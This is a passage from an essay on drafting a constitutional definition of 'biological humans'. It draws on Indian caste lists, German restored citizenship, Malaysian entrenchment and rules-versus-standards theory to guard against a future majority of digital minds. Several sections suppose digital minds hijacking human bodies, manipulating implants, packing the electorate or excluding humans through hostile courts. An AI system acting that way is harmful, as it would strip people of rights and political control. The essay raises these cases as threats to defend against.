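India uses lists instead of a general definition. The Scheduled Castes are communities that other Hindus treated as "untouchable", and their members have reserved seats in legislatures, government jobs and universities. Under Article 341, the president issues a list of these castes for each state, and after that only Parliament can add or remove one. Article 342 sets the same rules for the Scheduled Tribes. Parliament needs only an ordinary law to change the lists, so a majority there can alter them, though ministers and state governments cannot.

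The state of Bihar tried to get around this in 2015. It removed a weaving caste called Tanti-Tantwa from a state list of disadvantaged groups and had officials treat its members as belonging to Pan, a Scheduled Caste. The state called this a clarification, claiming that both names referred to the same people. The national government had already declined to support the change and wrote more than half a dozen letters of protest. Officials kept issuing Scheduled Caste certificates anyway, and a state court upheld the scheme.

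The Supreme Court struck down Bihar's change nine years later and ordered the state to return the posts to the Scheduled Castes. In *Dr. Bhim Rao Ambedkar Vichar Manch Bihar v. State of Bihar*, Justice Nath (2024) pointed out that Article 341 also covers parts of castes and groups within them, so a state cannot admit a group by attaching it to an existing entry. This wording made the case easy to decide, but the Scheduled Castes' protection had still been diluted for nine years.

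The president's order of 1950 also added a condition that is not in the constitution: it limited the Scheduled Castes to Hindus. Parliament later admitted Sikhs and Buddhists. IANS's *SC dismisses review plea against ruling denying SC status* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Supreme Court applied this rule to a man who had been a Christian pastor for more than a decade, holding that he could not use a law against caste violence under which he had accused several people. *Exclusion of Dalit converts from Scheduled Caste status revives constitutional dilemma* (Shekhar and Sridhar, 2026) questions whether a change of religion can justify denying protection against caste discrimination. An attacker may still see a Christian convert as untouchable.

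Another convert, Sameer Ahamed, failed to get onto a different list. Born to Hindu parents in Tamil Nadu, he became a Muslim in 2015 and applied for a certificate as a Labbai, one of seven Muslim communities for which the state reserves jobs and places. An official refused because Ahamed had "only converted to religion and not to the caste", as Justice Mishra (2026) records in *The Secretary To Government vs Sameer Ahamed N*. According to Choudhury's *Person who converts from Hinduism to Islam can't claim Backward Class Muslim*, the Supreme Court upheld a decision striking down a 2024 state order that would have helped some converts.

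### Germany's restored citizens

Article 116(2) of Germany's Basic Law gives people whose citizenship the Nazis took on political, racial or religious grounds, and their descendants, a right to get it back. Those who returned to live in Germany after the war count as never having lost it, unless they expressed a contrary wish. The Dominican court did the opposite in 2013 by declaring that people had never held a citizenship they had used for years.

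Amending the article would take a two-thirds vote in both houses of parliament, but officials narrowed it by interpreting the word "descendants". Tabbara's *Reparations for injustice* explains that they asked whether the person would have been born German if the Nazis had not acted, and answered by applying the citizenship law in force at the person's birth, including its discriminatory rules. One applicant was an American born in 1967 to a Jewish father who had lost his citizenship in 1938. Her parents were unmarried, and in 1967 a German father could not pass citizenship to a child born outside marriage, so officials and two courts rejected her claim.

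The Federal Constitutional Court ruled for her in 2020. The German Consulate General Hong Kong's *Latest news on citizenship* lists two groups who now qualify: people like her, born before July 1993, and children born before April 1953 to a foreign father and a married German mother who had lost her citizenship.

Another rule could have ended the right. Since 2000, a child born abroad to a German parent who was born abroad after 1999 normally becomes German only if the family registers the birth within a year. The responsible office applied this to victims' families too, so the first generation born after 1999 would have been the last to benefit. Tabbara argued that the legislature could not phase out a constitutional right like this. Parliament lifted the cut-off for these families in 2021, but by ordinary statute.

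### Precise rules or open standards

A speed limit of 80 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write but less to interpret and apply.

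If a rule costs F more to draft than a standard and saves c each time someone applies it, the rule is cheaper once the number of uses, n, is large enough:

n × c > F

Suppose a precise definition of biological humans cost 50 million dollars more to negotiate than a vague one but saved ten dollars per decision. It would pay for itself after five million decisions, and a class of eight billion people would require far more decisions than that.

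Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) treats a law's precision as separate from when its content is decided. A rule can therefore be as detailed as its drafter likes, though people often object that rules are crude. A drafter who worries about children from artificial wombs can write a rule about them instead of leaving the matter to a judge.

Drafters have more reason to choose precise rules over broad standards when they distrust whoever will interpret the text. A standard leaves most of the decision to a later judge, which is useful if the judge shares the drafters' aims and knows more than they did. A judge who serves a digital majority would also know more, but could use that knowledge to exclude people. Under a precise rule, a hostile court would at least have to misread the words openly, though the Dominican court's treatment of "in transit" shows that a court can do this.

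Discretion helps, however, when the interpreter is kinder than the lawmaker. In the occupied Netherlands, Hans Calmeyer saved people by accepting weak evidence under a murderous law. A constitution can allow for such discretion by using a standard only to add people whom the rules missed.

### Three model clauses

The first clause uses species alone: "This chapter protects every living member of the species *Homo sapiens*."

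The second definition uses descent: "This chapter protects every human being alive on 1 January 2030, and everyone who grows from the egg or sperm of a person it protects."

The third combines several tests with a non-loss rule:

1. This chapter protects any whole living organism that was a human being on 1 January 2030, that grew from the egg, sperm or body cell of someone protected, or that a court finds to be substantially human.
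2. Nobody loses this protection before their body dies. No body is dead while it breathes and responds, whatever its brain is made of.
3. Any living body that the state has treated as protected is protected.
4. A copy of a person's mind gains nothing from that person's protection.

| | Species clause | Descent clause | Combined clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited child | In, unless its lineage becomes a new species | In | In |
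| Implant user | In | In | In |
| Gradually replaced brain | Open to dispute | In, unless a court declares her dead | In |
| Upload | Out | Out | Out |
| Re-embodied upload | Probably in | Out if the body is a clone | In, as a new member |
| Remotely run body | In | In | In |
| Human-animal chimera | Out | Out | Arguable, because part of it grew from human cells |
| Resistance to narrowing | Weak | Fair | Strong |
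| Resistance to dilution | Weak | Fair | Weak |

The species clause is short, but a court or a committee of taxonomists could change its meaning. The descent clause protects members better, since nobody would have to examine them. Its weak point is the phrase "human being alive on 1 January 2030". A later court could read it as narrowly as Chief Justice Taney read "the people of the United States", and find that patients with brain stimulators had never counted as human beings. The clause also leaves out clones, children with machine-assembled genomes, and children born from embryos frozen before that date if both parents had died by then.

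The third paragraph of the combined clause prevents a ruling like Taney's, but it also makes dilution hard to reverse. A hostile government could grow a billion bodies for digital minds and treat them as protected for one day, after which they would be members for life.

The second paragraph has a similar drawback. It stops a judge from declaring the woman with the artificial brain dead, but it would also let somebody put a different mind into a dead member's skull, keep the body breathing and go on casting the member's vote. The combined clause is therefore a poor definition for voting rights, though it is a good one for the right to life.

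### Entrenchment as firm as the right

A constitution should make the definition as hard to amend as the rights that depend on it, which Malaysia's constitution fails to do. The rules on birth, death, proof and inheritance need the same protection. So does the amendment procedure, since a majority could otherwise relax it first and then change the definition. Malaysia protects its amendment procedure well, because the clause requiring the rulers' consent to certain amendments cannot itself be amended without their consent.

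Emergency powers are a less obvious way to get around a definition of biological humans. During a declared emergency, Malaysia's Parliament can override much of the constitution by ordinary law, but not its provisions on religion, citizenship or language. The definition would need the same exemption.

The law could also give the protected class a veto over amendments, through an assembly that only its members elect. The veto would fail if the majority had already filled the class with newcomers. Entrenchment does not protect against a hostile court, so membership disputes might go to a separate court with some judges chosen by the assembly.

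### Presumption and non-loss

A schedule to Malaysia's constitution requires officials to presume that a newborn found abandoned was born there to a mother with permanent residence, until someone shows otherwise. This spares the child from having to prove facts it could not prove. But the same schedule bars courts from hearing appeals against the federal government's citizenship decisions or reviewing them, so the presumption gives little protection if an official rejects it. A presumption that people are biologically human would therefore need to include a right to go to an independent court.

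Article 16 of Germany's Basic Law, which forbids the state to deprive anyone of citizenship, is a model for the non-loss rule. *Naturalizations Obtained by Fraud* (2019) traces the ban to the Nazis' abuse of nationality law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the ban does not protect someone who obtained citizenship by deception. Such an exception is reasonable, but Myanmar's law had one too, so a drafter should limit it to the person's own proven lies and to the first few years after admission, and should exempt the person's children.

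### Exit by declaration

In Malaysia and India, people can lose a legal status by changing their religion, even though many convert for unrelated reasons. A digital majority could similarly treat an implant or a digital spouse as a sign that someone had left the protected class. A constitution could prevent this by letting people leave only by written declaration, made after independent advice and not in exchange for any benefit. The declaration should give up only reserved votes and seats, not the right to life.

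The declaration should also be revocable. The digital mind that runs a hijacked body could sign for it, and someone who can alter a woman's implant might make her want to leave. If the decision were final, a brief takeover would be enough to remove her for good. Revocability lets her return once the interference stops. People could also leave whenever membership was inconvenient and come back before an important vote, but a waiting period of a year or two would prevent most of that.

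### Limits and delays on entry

The combined clause needs a limit on entry because it lets in many kinds of newcomers. An eighteen-year wait to vote applies to everyone equally and needs no list of who came from a laboratory. But the wait only postpones the problem if laboratories can grow bodies faster than people have children.

An annual cap on new voters would last longer. If laboratory-grown newcomers could add at most 0.5% to the electorate each year, and births balanced deaths among everyone else, the original members and their descendants would keep a majority for about 139 years. At 2% a year, they would keep it for 35 years. Neither limit should apply to the right to life, since newcomers can be killed while they wait to vote.

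### Separate definitions for separate rights

The Indian pastor lost both his eligibility for reserved jobs and seats and his protection from caste violence because one definition governed both. There is an argument for reserving jobs and seats for a closed list of castes, because each new group leaves less for the others, but this does not apply to protection from violence. A constitution for biological humans could therefore use the combined clause for rights to life, food and fair trials, and the descent clause with an entry cap for rights to votes and land.

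Each boundary between two definitions, however, gives a hostile majority something else to exploit. It might reclassify clean water from a basic need to a shared resource, moving it to the narrower class. Naming each right beside its definition would make that harder.

### Scheduled review

Several US states have banned legal personhood for AI. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost counts at least nine state legislatures that have passed or considered such a law. None of the texts has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review, and none distinguishes present AI systems from later ones. Rost objects that a legislature that turned out to be wrong would have no mechanism for noticing, though he does not argue that today's systems are conscious.

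He suggests three remedies. A law could lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it, a major scientific assessment could trigger a compulsory review, or a standing committee could advise legislators, as Britain's committee on animal sentience does.

Rost overstates the problem when he writes that these laws close the question permanently, because a later legislature can repeal any of them by a simple majority. His criticism is stronger against an entrenched definition, which might outlast everyone who understood its assumptions. But an expiry date would be dangerous in a definition of protected people, because they would lose their protection when it lapsed, whereas the lapse of a ban on AI personhood gives legislators back a choice.

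India shows how this can happen. Its constitution originally reserved legislative seats for Scheduled Castes and Tribes for ten years, and Parliament has extended the period seven times. The constitution also let the president appoint up to two Anglo-Indians, people of mixed European and Indian descent, to the lower house. In December 2019 Parliament renewed the reserved seats but let the Anglo-Indian ones lapse the following month. The government cited a census count of 296 Anglo-Indians in the country, a figure the community rejected as far too low.

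A safer review would leave the definition in force if nobody acted. Bihar has to revise its lists of disadvantaged groups every ten years and consult a commission when it does. A constitution could require a similar review of people whom the definition had missed. The reviewers could propose extending the basic guarantees to those people, but could not propose removing anyone's protection.

### Three objections

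Nearly all these devices make the definition hard to change. Its drafters will make mistakes, and safeguards against a hostile majority would also stop a well-meaning one from correcting them. Digital minds might also prove trustworthy, and people might then want a single citizenship for everyone. Letting the protected class consent to changes would partly solve the problem, but its members would have to vote away their own advantages.

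People whom the definition already protects may also abuse it. Since 1971, Malaysia's constitution has allowed Parliament to ban the questioning of Malay privileges, and the sedition law does so. *Special position of Malays constitutionally guaranteed, says Azalina* (The Star, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the minister Azalina Othman Said called a parliamentary question about alleged threats to the Malays' position too general and a request for opinion. Members of a protected class can also exclude each other. Dozens of American tribes have expelled members, in some cases while sharing casino profits among those who remained. A non-loss rule should therefore bind the class as well as the state, and the constitution should protect the right to criticise the definition.

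The hardest objection to answer is the injustice to those just outside the line. Sameer Ahamed married into a Muslim community and raised two children in it, but could not join the category the state had made for it. The descent clause would likewise exclude a re-embodied upload whose body came from a cloned cell, while including a neighbour whose body came from an embryo. No definition avoids this injustice, but a constitution can reduce what outsiders lose by being excluded. Malaysia's Article 153, for example, lets the government reserve future posts and licences for Malays but not take existing ones from anyone else. A constitution could similarly reserve powers for biological humans without letting them take outsiders' homes or lives.

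### Devices that work against each other

A cap on laboratory-grown newcomers works only if officials know who was grown in a laboratory, but a presumption of membership bars them from asking. Recording each body's origin when it leaves the machine would avoid questioning everyone else, but it would create a list that persecutors could use.

The non-loss rule conflicts with limits on entry. If a government breaks the cap and admits a million people illegally, the rule protects them too. A court could let them keep their basic rights and suspend only their votes, if it acted within a short fixed period. A longer period would give a hostile court time to suspend real members.

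Revocable exit also weakens entry limits, because a large group could leave and return together. Returning members should not count towards the cap, or the majority could use it to keep them out.

Separate definitions ease these three conflicts, since most of them concern the right to vote rather than the right to life. Separate definitions do not help with the conflict between entrenching the text and reviewing it. If reviewers can change the text, a majority will try to appoint them, and if they can only advise, a majority that benefits from an error can ignore them.
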